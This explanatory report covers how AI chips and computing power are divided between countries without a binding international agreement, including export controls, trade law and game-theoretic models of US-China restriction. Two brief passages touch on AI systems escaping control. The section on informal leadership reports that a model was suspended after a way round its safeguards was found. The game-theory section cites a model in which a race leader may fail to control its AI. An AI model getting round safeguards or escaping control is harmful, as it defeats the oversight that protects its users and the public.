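# How chips and computing power are divided between countries without a binding agreement

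## What is being allocated, who holds it and which rules exist

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators. Compute is the processing capacity these chips supply for training and running AI systems. A few firms in a few countries make nearly all of the leading chips, and buyers want more than those firms can produce. No treaty or international body decides how many chips each country receives. The division depends instead on prices, long-term supply contracts, national export licences, deals between governments and acts of retaliation. A binding regime would replace some of this with an agreement that obliges states to follow set rules on who may receive chips or compute, and that provides a way to check and enforce those rules.

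### One chip, from design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs the B300, one of its recent AI chips, but does not manufacture it. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and produces a set of files that describe the chip's physical layout. The American companies Google, Amazon and AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips, but Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the inputs to AI, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Design is therefore the first chokepoint, a step that so few firms or countries can perform that whoever controls it can cut others off.

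The files go to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry (a firm that manufactures chips designed by others). TSMC builds up the circuits on silicon wafers, thin discs usually 30 centimetres across, using machines that print patterns with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). Its chief executive expects planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). ASML's output limits chip production slowly, by restricting how many new factories chipmakers can equip.

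TSMC's production capacity already limits the supply of advanced chips. The company fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips and needs two to four years to build a new plant, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona and plans five more plants there, so Taiwan's dominance in advanced chip fabrication may weaken, but only over years.

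A processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies, and its older H200 has 141. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. According to CNAS, the wider memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated cycles of boom and bust bankrupted most of the rest.

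The memory then goes to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. This step is a second chokepoint in Taiwan, also controlled by TSMC.

A chokepoint is not necessarily a bottleneck, the step that limits total output. ASML, for example, would still be the only source of EUV machines in a glut. The bottleneck has shifted over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) places it in packaging in late 2024 and early 2025 and in memory from 2025, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. By May 2026, CNAS also ranked TSMC's wafers among the tightest constraints.

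Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chip in a server, which goes to a data centre. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and a large site holds many thousands of them. No single firm or country controls this last step. It requires electricity, land and a grid connection, which many countries have. According to CNAS, power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, before chips took its place.

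A leading chip depends on American design, Dutch machines, Taiwanese fabrication and mostly Korean memory, and none of the four can currently make one alone. China has built a separate supply chain around Huawei, whose products made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

### Four things to compete for

The "chips" that governments and companies compete for are at least four different things, and a rule that governs one of them can leave the others unaffected.

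Fabrication capacity is allocated first. Buyers reserve production slots for wafers, memory and packaging long before the chips are made. In 2026 some customers were offering twice the regular price to secure these inputs, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Governments can shift capacity without owning any of it. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, for which American firms had confirmed orders, so the Chinese buyers lost their production slots as well as the chips.

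Governments can restrict the movement of finished chips across borders through export controls, which are national rules that forbid sending a good abroad, or giving access to it, without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American controls. BIS grades chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

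Data-centre capacity is a separate resource from chips, because one country may be allowed to buy chips but lack the electricity to run them, while another has spare electricity and hosts machines for foreigners. The United States has 5,427 operational data centres, 45% of the world total, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade cited by The Asset. Such counts are misleading, however, because sites differ greatly in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

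Remote access means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, without importing them. A company in Shenzhen can train a model on processors in Malaysia, and no chip ever enters China. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this practice, which, as Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) summarises it, covers operators outside the United States that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate owners in China and other arms-embargoed countries. (The rule, like other recent US government texts, uses the name Super Intelligence, or SI, for artificial intelligence.)

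### Who has the compute now

Chips differ greatly in processing power, so counting them requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing capacity. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and software, so it probably overstates the capability of chips that are weak in either.

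In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 was located in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter.

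The 72% and 71% figures are similar but measure different things. The customs figure counts chips located in the United States, regardless of who owns them. The ownership figure counts chips owned by five firms, including those abroad, where the firms often build. It also omits smaller American owners such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute.

China's share depends heavily on whether chips are counted by owner or by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world stock at the end of 2025, half the share by location. The ownership figure covers only Huawei's chips and those that Chinese firms bought through official channels, so it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about 3% of the world stock, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6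 million. Adding the median brings China to roughly 8%. The remaining gap is small enough that different dates and methods could explain it.

Neither figure captures what Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that about a fifth of China's compute came from remote access in November 2026, most of it in the Malaysian state of Johor. A customs count credits a rented chip in Johor to Malaysia, and an ownership count credits it to the cloud company that owns it. Only a count by user would credit it to China, and nobody has a reliable one. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, two analysts worked separately, one adding up every source of chips and the other working back from what Chinese models would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents,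 including rented machines. That would be roughly a tenth to an eighth of the world stock, though the analysts were confident only of the order of magnitude. The newsletter's estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November, when it adopted a new model for estimating that share.

Counts of Chinese computing sites probably err mostly on the low side. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on large AI computing clusters and treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

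The same difficulty affects figures for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many can be used through the cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they train on, and a European firm that rents from Microsoft may be using chips that every published count includes in the US total.

Which measure matters depends on who might cut off whose access to chips. A government can seize or switch off chips on its own soil, and an owner can decline to renew a lease. A customer who rents chips abroad has a contract but still depends on the host government and the owner being willing to keep them available.

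On every measure, the United States holds most of the world's compute and China holds between a twentieth and an eighth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so recent sales make up much of the total and these shares could change fairly quickly.

### Why no binding rule applies

Two existing sets of international rules come close to covering chips and computing power. The closer is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has kept common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) since 1996. Members agree to control exports of everything on the lists, whose categories include computers and electronics. But the decision to allow or refuse any transfer remains "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". The Stockholm International Peace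 Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the guidelines and lists of such groups as "politically rather than legally binding", so one member cannot take another to court over a sale.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's membership is a further obstacle. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are all outside it, so it lacks the place that makes the chips and several of the places that most want them. Russia is a member and can veto decisions, because they require consensus. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto kept several additions off the control lists, and a growing number of states responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. The European Commission did so in September 2025, when it added advanced computing circuits and chipmaking equipment to the EU's list, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia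 blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reported. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced changes concerning lasers, cameras, parachutes and similar items, and did not mention AI chips.

The Wassenaar Arrangement would not allocate anything even if it were legally binding, because it does not entitle any country to a supply. Its lists identify exports for governments to monitor, and its stated purpose is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and sensitive goods.

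The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind its members and appear to forbid much of what governments now do with chips. Article XI:1 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, bars members from restricting exports with quotas or licences. But Article XXI lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. Members disagree about who judges whether those circumstances exist.

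China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, when it requested consultations with the United States, the first formal stage of a dispute. In the case, numbered DS615, China invokes Article XI:1 along with provisions on equal treatment, transparency, services and intellectual property. The case page of the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, gives the status as pending and lists no panel of judges. Its last entries, from February 2023, are American replies to requests by Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations. In the reply to Taiwan, USTR restated the American position that the WTO cannot review questions of national security.

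WTO panels have rejected that position in other cases, as Hong Kong reminded the United States at a meeting covered by Trade Law Daily (2024). The rulings have had little effect because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal. A government that loses before a panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that has no judges. The United States could do the same if China pressed DS615 to a panel and won. Even if China won a final ruling and the controls stayed in place, the WTO could not order Nvidia to sell chips. It could at most authorize China to retaliate against American trade.

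### Shortage, escalation and stable arrangement

People disagree about whether the lack of a binding agreement matters because they disagree about which of three outcomes it leads to. The terms for these outcomes are often used loosely, so it helps to define each by events an outsider could observe.

A shortage exists when buyers who can pay the going price, and who hold any licence they need, still cannot get chips or compute. The signs are refused orders, lengthening queues, and rising rental prices for old hardware, which would normally get cheaper. By this standard there was a shortage in 2026. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity, and found that the H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. A Chinese company without a licence faces exclusion rather than a shortage, and this could continue even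 if chips were plentiful elsewhere.

In an escalation, one government restricts trade in chips or in something needed to make them, another responds with its own restriction, and the exchange then widens to more goods, more countries or heavier penalties. The most serious sign would be a move from trade measures to force, such as a blockade. A threat alone does not count as escalation. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that on 17 November 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures if the United States persisted with its rule on remote access. That was a warning, and it would become escalation once China acted and the United States replied in kind.

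An arrangement is stable if its terms still hold after one side has had both a reason and the means to break them. The signs of stability are that promised chips arrive, governments renew terms when they expire, and neither side adds major restrictions between renewals. A few months without conflict are only weak evidence. A stable arrangement need not be fair or provide plenty of compute, since it could last for years while most countries held almost none. The trade truce that the United States and China reached in 2025 is due to expire in January 2027, which will test its stability.

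## Why some hold that no binding regime is needed

People who see no need for a binding regime mostly accept that chips are scarce and that the United States and China could slide into escalation, but they expect something other than a treaty to deal with these problems. Some expect prices to end the shortage. Others expect states to avoid escalation, either because the United States and its allies can keep order informally or because Washington and Beijing could each do the other serious economic harm.

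### Prices and long contracts

TSMC cannot meet demand for its most advanced processes, so some buyers must go without. Defenders of the market would allocate the chips by price. The buyer who expects to earn the most from a chip will offer the most for it, and the high price helps pay for the next factory. Because a plant takes years to build, its owner must commit billions of dollars on a guess about future demand. A long contract shifts part of that risk to the customer. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The agency expected that spending to rise a further 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion.

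On this view, a quota sends chips to places that value them less and turns away customers whose orders would have justified a new plant. The nearest thing to a worldwide quota was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained its terms in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The United States and 18 friendly countries faced no limit on chips, while China and other arms-embargoed countries were allowed none. Most of the rest of the world was capped at roughly 50,000 H100s per country, with an exemption for orders below about 1,700 and a separate route for large operators that passed security checks.

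Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued in the same discussion that Nvidia could not resell all the blocked chips at home, because Western countries did not have enough data centres to put them in. Some sales would be lost, and with less demand, suppliers would have less reason to expand. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, expected the large cloud companies to get approvals but doubted that a small cloud supplier in Nepal would.

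How much a quota discourages investment depends on what limits output. In 2026 the limit was factory capacity, so when H200 sales to China stalled, American orders filled the production slots. A quota would discourage investment more in a slump, and memory makers, who have been through several, have to plan for another. The second Trump administration dropped the framework, so its effect on investment never became clear. Corporate warnings are also weak evidence. One participant in the ChinaTalk discussion recalled companies that called a rule catastrophic and later told shareholders it would make no difference.

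The best objection is that these contracts affect people who are not party to them. ABC News reports that memory makers are moving production towards AI components, which reduces supplies for consumer electronics and raises prices. Someone who never uses AI therefore pays more for a phone. An economist could answer that higher memory prices lead manufacturers to make more memory. That answer is fair for phones but weaker for a poor country's health ministry that loses an auction for compute to an advertising company, because willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need.

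A further difficulty is political. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane used the word "harmony" for a situation in which each party's pursuit of its own interest automatically helps the others reach their goals, as in an idealised competitive market. He replied to those who would leave the world economy to markets that governments, without cooperation, each intervene for their own benefit. Chips fit this description well, since licences already decide much of who may buy them. A free world market in chips would need an agreement among governments to stop interfering, and such an agreement could be binding. The case against quotas is therefore a case against one kind of binding regime, and does not count against a regime that forbids quotas.

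Plants that companies started in 2025 and 2026 should be running by about 2030. If buyers with money are still waiting for chips then, the market argument will have failed. It will also have failed if suppliers are still choosing among customers instead of raising prices. TSMC has reportedly refused requests for extra capacity, which is early evidence that suppliers do not allocate by price alone.

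### A leader and its allies

According to hegemonic stability theory, the international economy is most stable when one dominant state, the hegemon, has the means and the will to keep it in order. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger did much to develop the idea, arguing that a stable international monetary system needed such a power. Such order is a public good, meaning that states benefit from it whether or not they help maintain it, so most will leave that to others. But a very large state gains so much from order that it will maintain it alone if necessary.

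Applied to chips, the theory is that the United States accepts lost sales and the expense of enforcement, while a few friendly governments handle the production steps it does not control. This is practical because there are few suppliers. The Biden administration coordinated its October 2022 controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It revised them in 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, without waiting for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Speed matters because chips improve so quickly that a treaty with a fixed performance threshold would soon cover the wrong machines. Heim told ChinaTalk that ordinary devices will eventually cross any such threshold, so somebody has to keep deciding whether to move it.

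The theory only partly fits chips. A working monetary system benefits nearly every state that trades, but controls that keep chips from China benefit the United States and perhaps its allies, and harm China and any country that would have hosted Chinese data centres. Those countries have no reason to regard the leader's order as a public good.

Keohane accepted that a hegemon often helps to create international rules but denied that the rules must decay when the hegemon's power declines. Regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so cooperation can outlast the conditions that produced it. Governments can even start cooperating without a hegemon if their shared interests are strong enough. They also do not have to negotiate, because one government may adjust its policy to suit another. The European Commission's adoption of the controls that Russia had blocked looks like this kind of cooperation,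 because no treaty obliged the Commission to act.

Keohane's book, however, gives limited support to people who want no regime at all. Its argument about maintenance applies to rules that already exist, and few exist for AI chips beyond some national controls that are about four years old. Keohane also set out to explain why governments find regimes useful. The book's starting definition of a regime includes implicit as well as explicit rules, so the book supports having informal rules over having none, but provides little evidence on whether the rules need to be binding.

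A leading country may change the policies that others rely on. The United States required licences for advanced chips bound for China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the US government, and in January 2026 BIS began to review such applications case by case, according to a timeline in ABC News. Ten months later BIS tightened its controls again. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes new licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition that the United States had announced less than a year earlier. Singapore had also objected, along with India and the United Arab Emirates, to being placed in the second tier of the Diffusion Framework.

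Defenders of informal order count quick adjustment as its great merit, but it can be a drawback for the governments affected. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, gives an example from AI models. Anthropic, the American laboratory that makes the Claude models, suspended its Fable 5 model within days of launch, after the discovery of a way round its safeguards led to an abrupt export-control shutdown that affected every user. The paper reports a backlash from industry and middle powers, and growing interest in open-weight models, which users can run on their own machines and nobody can switch off from abroad.

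The next time the United States reverses its policy, its allies' behaviour would be a good test of informal leadership. If the Netherlands and Japan kept their own controls while Washington loosened its controls, the order would have held without its leader's full support, as Keohane's theory allows. If they licensed machines that Washington wanted blocked, or if partner countries began to buy Huawei's chips as insurance, informal leadership would have failed.

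### Deny or sell

Those who trust American leadership agree that the United States should have the most advanced chips and that the rest of the world should build on American technology. They disagree about how to use that leadership in dealing with China.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for denying China computing power. The company regards compute as the most important ingredient of advanced AI, and thinks Chinese laboratories have plenty of talent and energy but are most short of compute. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured by total processing performance. Anthropic wants Washington to stop smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese laboratories and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it took those steps and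 also acted against Chinese firms that train models on the outputs of American models. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) had already called chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also defends the lead on safety grounds. In a September 2026 essay quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he argued that democracies need the largest possible lead over autocracies so that they have "breathing room" to develop AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favours coordinating with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also supports three bills to tighten those controls, which lawmakers are negotiating to include in a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026, according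 to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told members of the House that an American standard can strengthen Washington's power to shape who gets the most advanced technology (*'I take full responsibility'*). He argues that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow before it competes abroad. He compared the danger to the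 contest over 5G telephone networks, but conceded that national security must rule out some sales (Business Today, *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*).

Supporters call the strategy "revenue denial". The Dossier's *Jensen Huang is a patriot, and he has a genuine strategy* explains that when a Chinese company buys an older Nvidia chip instead of a domestic one, a Chinese chipmaker loses money it could have spent on catching up. The commentary's model is China's hold on rare earths, which Beijing gained by exporting them. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-wrote the White House's AI policy, has argued for letting Nvidia sell China all but its latest generation of chips. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds this hard to reconcile with Sacks's warnings that China is three to six months behind and that America would no longer be the leading country if it lost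 the AI race.

Supporters and opponents of selling chips to China each think the other side has misread Chinese industry. Supporters accuse opponents of handing customers to Huawei. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls and that Chinese firms still cannot get the machines and memory they need. It also disputes the argument that American sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, China runs its own economy partly on American chips, which frees Chinese chips for export to poorer countries.

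Much therefore depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or chipmaking machines. Every Nvidia sale hurts them if they lack customers, but adds to China's total supply of chips if they already sell everything they can make. Huawei's small output and the persistent demand for smuggled chips suggest that machines were the tighter limit in 2026, which supports denying China Nvidia's chips for now. If Huawei's chips went unsold while Nvidia's were available, that would support selling them.

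A second problem with the case for selling chips is that dependence gives Washington power only if it might one day cut customers off, and every cut-off gives the others a reason to look elsewhere. The weak point in the case for denying them is the assumption that a lead will last. Rhodium Group says it is hubris to believe that the United States can lock in its advantage, and argues that the controls have pushed China to compete in cheap models and their everyday industrial use, where it needs less compute.

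Both camps have money at stake. Huang complained in 2025 that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was effectively closed to American firms, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic competes with the laboratories that tighter controls would hold back.

### Mutual dependence

Some expect restraint without trusting the United States to lead, because China needs foreign chips and chipmaking machines, while American manufacturers and their allies need Chinese raw materials, magnets and batteries. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing controls these inputs tightly enough to choke off American production of robots and autonomous vehicles.

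Suppose that a new restriction would gain a government *G*, but that the other side would retaliate with probability *p* and cause it a loss of *C*. The government holds back as long as *pC* exceeds *G*, so a believable threat can restrain it without a treaty. Keohane cites studies of international crises and game experiments in which strategies that mixed threats with rewards often secured cooperation better than persuasion and good example alone.

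But both governments are working to make *C* smaller. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is reducing its exposure to American chokepoints while strengthening its own, and considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole chain. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think American pressure could speed the move to domestic chips. The Atlantic Council notes that Washington has announced plans for a preferential trade bloc in critical minerals, although the members of Pax Silica still depend on outsiders for supply. The two sides are unlikely to end their dependence at the same time. Whichever does so first will have less to fear from retaliation, which gives the other a reason to use its leverage before losing it.

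The dispute over chip sales to China is also relevant. Selling prolongs China's dependence, which preserves one half of the mutual threat, while refusing to sell gives Beijing another reason to end that dependence.

The United States issued its rule on remote access in November 2026 while China still held its chokepoints, so dependence does not prevent every restriction. The argument can still hold if both sides avoid the measures that would hurt most. It would be wrong if China responded by cutting off critical minerals, the United States retaliated in a similar way, and the restrictions kept growing while each country still needed the other. Restraint that lasted long after one side stopped depending on the other would also count against the argument, because something other than dependence would then be causing it.

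## Why others expect escalation or exclusion

Mutual dependence restrains governments only if each side can hurt the other about equally, and critics doubt that this is true of trade networks. Keohane and the political scientist Joseph Nye expected dependence to even out over time as new centres of trade and finance appeared. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that networks tend to become more lopsided as they grow, and that governments at the centre learn to use their position against others.

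### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman argue that companies prefer a supplier or service that many others already use, because it is cheaper, has more experience and connects them to more partners. Newcomers make the same choice, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic without any government having planned it. Leaving a hub is then expensive unless many others leave too.

A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information on everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. It can also shut users out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

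Having a network on its territory does not by itself let a government monitor the network's users or exclude them. The United States and its European allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers. Washington could collect internet data through American companies but had no legal means of making them cut other countries off. The European Union had authority over SWIFT but could use it only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions.

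The United States can restrict access to AI chips through export licences issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Licensing also lets it collect information, though this gets less attention than the power to exclude. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a draft BIS rule, withdrawn in March 2026, that would have required operators of medium-sized computing clusters abroad to disclose what each data centre was for, who rented it and the architecture of the models it ran.

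Leading AI chips come from so few sellers that a government can control a point through which nearly all of them must pass. This makes it easier to cut countries off from these chips than from oil, which has too many sellers for any government to control such a point.

Countries that fear a cut-off can withdraw from the network, look for hubs of their own to retaliate with, or try to rebuild the network around themselves. In Farrell and Newman's example, the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, which appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Anthropic is right that China's chip programmes predate the 2022 controls, but some of that earlier effort followed the ZTE cut-off.

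Farrell and Newman think allies could weaken American power faster than rivals could, because allies control other hubs or could build them. This description fits the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan quite well in the chip industry.

### Threats and defences together

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal model with three stages. Governments first set taxes and subsidies for their own firms. A dominant state then demands payments or political concessions from foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse. Finally, the firms produce with the inputs they still have.

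A foreign firm complies with a dominant state's demands as long as doing so leaves it no worse off than being cut off. Suppose the firm would earn 100 with the dominant state's input and 60 without it. The dominant state can then demand up to 40, leaving the firm with 60 whether it complies or refuses. The firm's own government therefore gains nothing from access to the input, but gains from anything that raises what the firm would earn without it. In the simplest version of the model, the government bans the foreign input and subsidises a domestic substitute.

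A country cannot build a substitute in the middle of a cut-off, so it has to defend itself before any threat is carried out. When governments do this by leaving the shared system, each departure makes the system less useful to those who remain, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Every country ends up worse off than if nobody had been able to make threats.

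Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that the complete break-up is an extreme case, and their fuller model produces only a tendency in that direction. The simple version also describes payment systems, which become more useful with every bank that joins. Shared software makes this partly true of Nvidia's chips, but an H100 in Brazil calculates just as fast if Indonesia stops buying them. The loop is therefore probably weaker for chips, although each government still has its own reason to seek a substitute.

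Clayton and colleagues' most useful finding for chips is that a state controlling 95% of an input has far more power than one controlling 85%, because the extra 10% supplied by others gives a medium-sized country an alternative. Huawei would therefore not have to match Nvidia to weaken Washington's leverage, and a modest but dependable export business might be enough.

Fragmentation also depends on how strict the dominant state's export controls are. In a separate game model by Yoon and colleagues, summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), very strict controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. The most effective controls fall between the two.

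### A game between two suppliers

In Clayton and colleagues' model, only one country can make threats, but the United States and China can both make them. A simple game captures the problem. In each round, each country either supplies the other or restricts supply. The numbers in the game represent how much each government values the result.

| | China supplies | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **United States supplies** | Both get 3 | United States 0, China 5 |
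| **United States restricts** | United States 5, China 0 | Both get 1 |

In a single round, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by restricting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other supplies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other restricts. Both therefore restrict and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had supplied.

Repetition can change the result. Let *w* be the weight a government places on the next round compared with the present one. It combines patience with the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose each side supplies until the other restricts, and from then on restricts for good. Continued supply is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *w*). A government that restricts now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Supplying is at least as good when

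*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from restricting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from restricting when the other side doesn't expect it and the payoff when both sides keep restricting.

Suppose both governments think that a lead in AI could be decisive, so that restricting first is worth 9 instead of 5. The threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. Governments that put a weight of 0.6 on the future would no longer cooperate, even though only their belief about the value of a lead has changed. If the winner kept receiving 9 in every later round, no weight on the future would be high enough to sustain cooperation, because the loser would have no way to retaliate.

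*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, each side can retaliate after an attack, so the worse a war would be, the more a state would need to gain from striking first. In the paper's model of an AI race, the country that comes second cannot retaliate. If the leader controls its AI, it dominates the second country, and if it does not, both are ruined, so the second country gains no safety by waiting.

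Short truces lower *w*. A government that values next year at 90% of this year, and sees a 60% chance that a one-year truce will be renewed, has a *w* of 0.54, just above the first threshold and well below the second. The chance of five such renewals in a row is about 8%. A truce with a fixed end and no prospect of renewal is even worse, because both sides will restrict in the last round, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Real players cooperate more than this reasoning predicts. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same four payoffs, cites experiments in which players who knew the end date cooperated a good deal early on and stopped as the end approached.

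Hidden violations raise the threshold for *w*. If a country can restrict for two rounds before the other side notices, it collects the high payoff twice, so *w*² must reach the original threshold. If detection takes three rounds, *w*³ must reach it.

| Rounds before the other side responds | Weight needed if restricting first is worth 5 | Weight needed if it is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
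| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Slow customs clearance could plausibly be a hidden restriction, because an official can always blame paperwork. False accusations can also end cooperation. If each round carries a 10% chance that one side wrongly accuses the other, and an accusation ends cooperation for good, supply lasts ten rounds on average. Governments can reduce that risk by retaliating briefly and then forgiving, but a milder punishment deters less.

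The game is misleading partly because it assumes that both governments prefer mutual supply to mutual restriction. Anyone who regards Chinese compute as a danger in itself, as Anthropic does, may prefer mutual restriction. Patience and inspection will not lead a government with that preference to resume supply. Much of the American argument over selling chips is about whether mutual supply, scored 3 in the table, is better for the United States than mutual restriction, scored 1.

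The game also treats the payoffs as fixed, but a real restriction changes them. After several years without foreign chips, China would have more of its own and would gain less from a return to trade. Governments can also restrict trade partially, by licensing older chips and withholding new ones, which leaves room for bargaining that the table doesn't show.

Interests also differ within countries. *GPS-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents played 13 parties to the 2022 chip controls. Their opinions followed interest more than nationality. Chinese chipmakers and laboratories, TSMC, the European Union and India all favoured adjusting the controls, while the simulated Chinese government preferred to keep them because they justified its drive for self-reliance. Yet none of the 77 coalitions the agents formed for joint action crossed the US-China divide. Role-playing by language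 models is weak evidence of what governments would do, but the simulated Chinese position illustrates how a restriction can have supporters in the country it targets.

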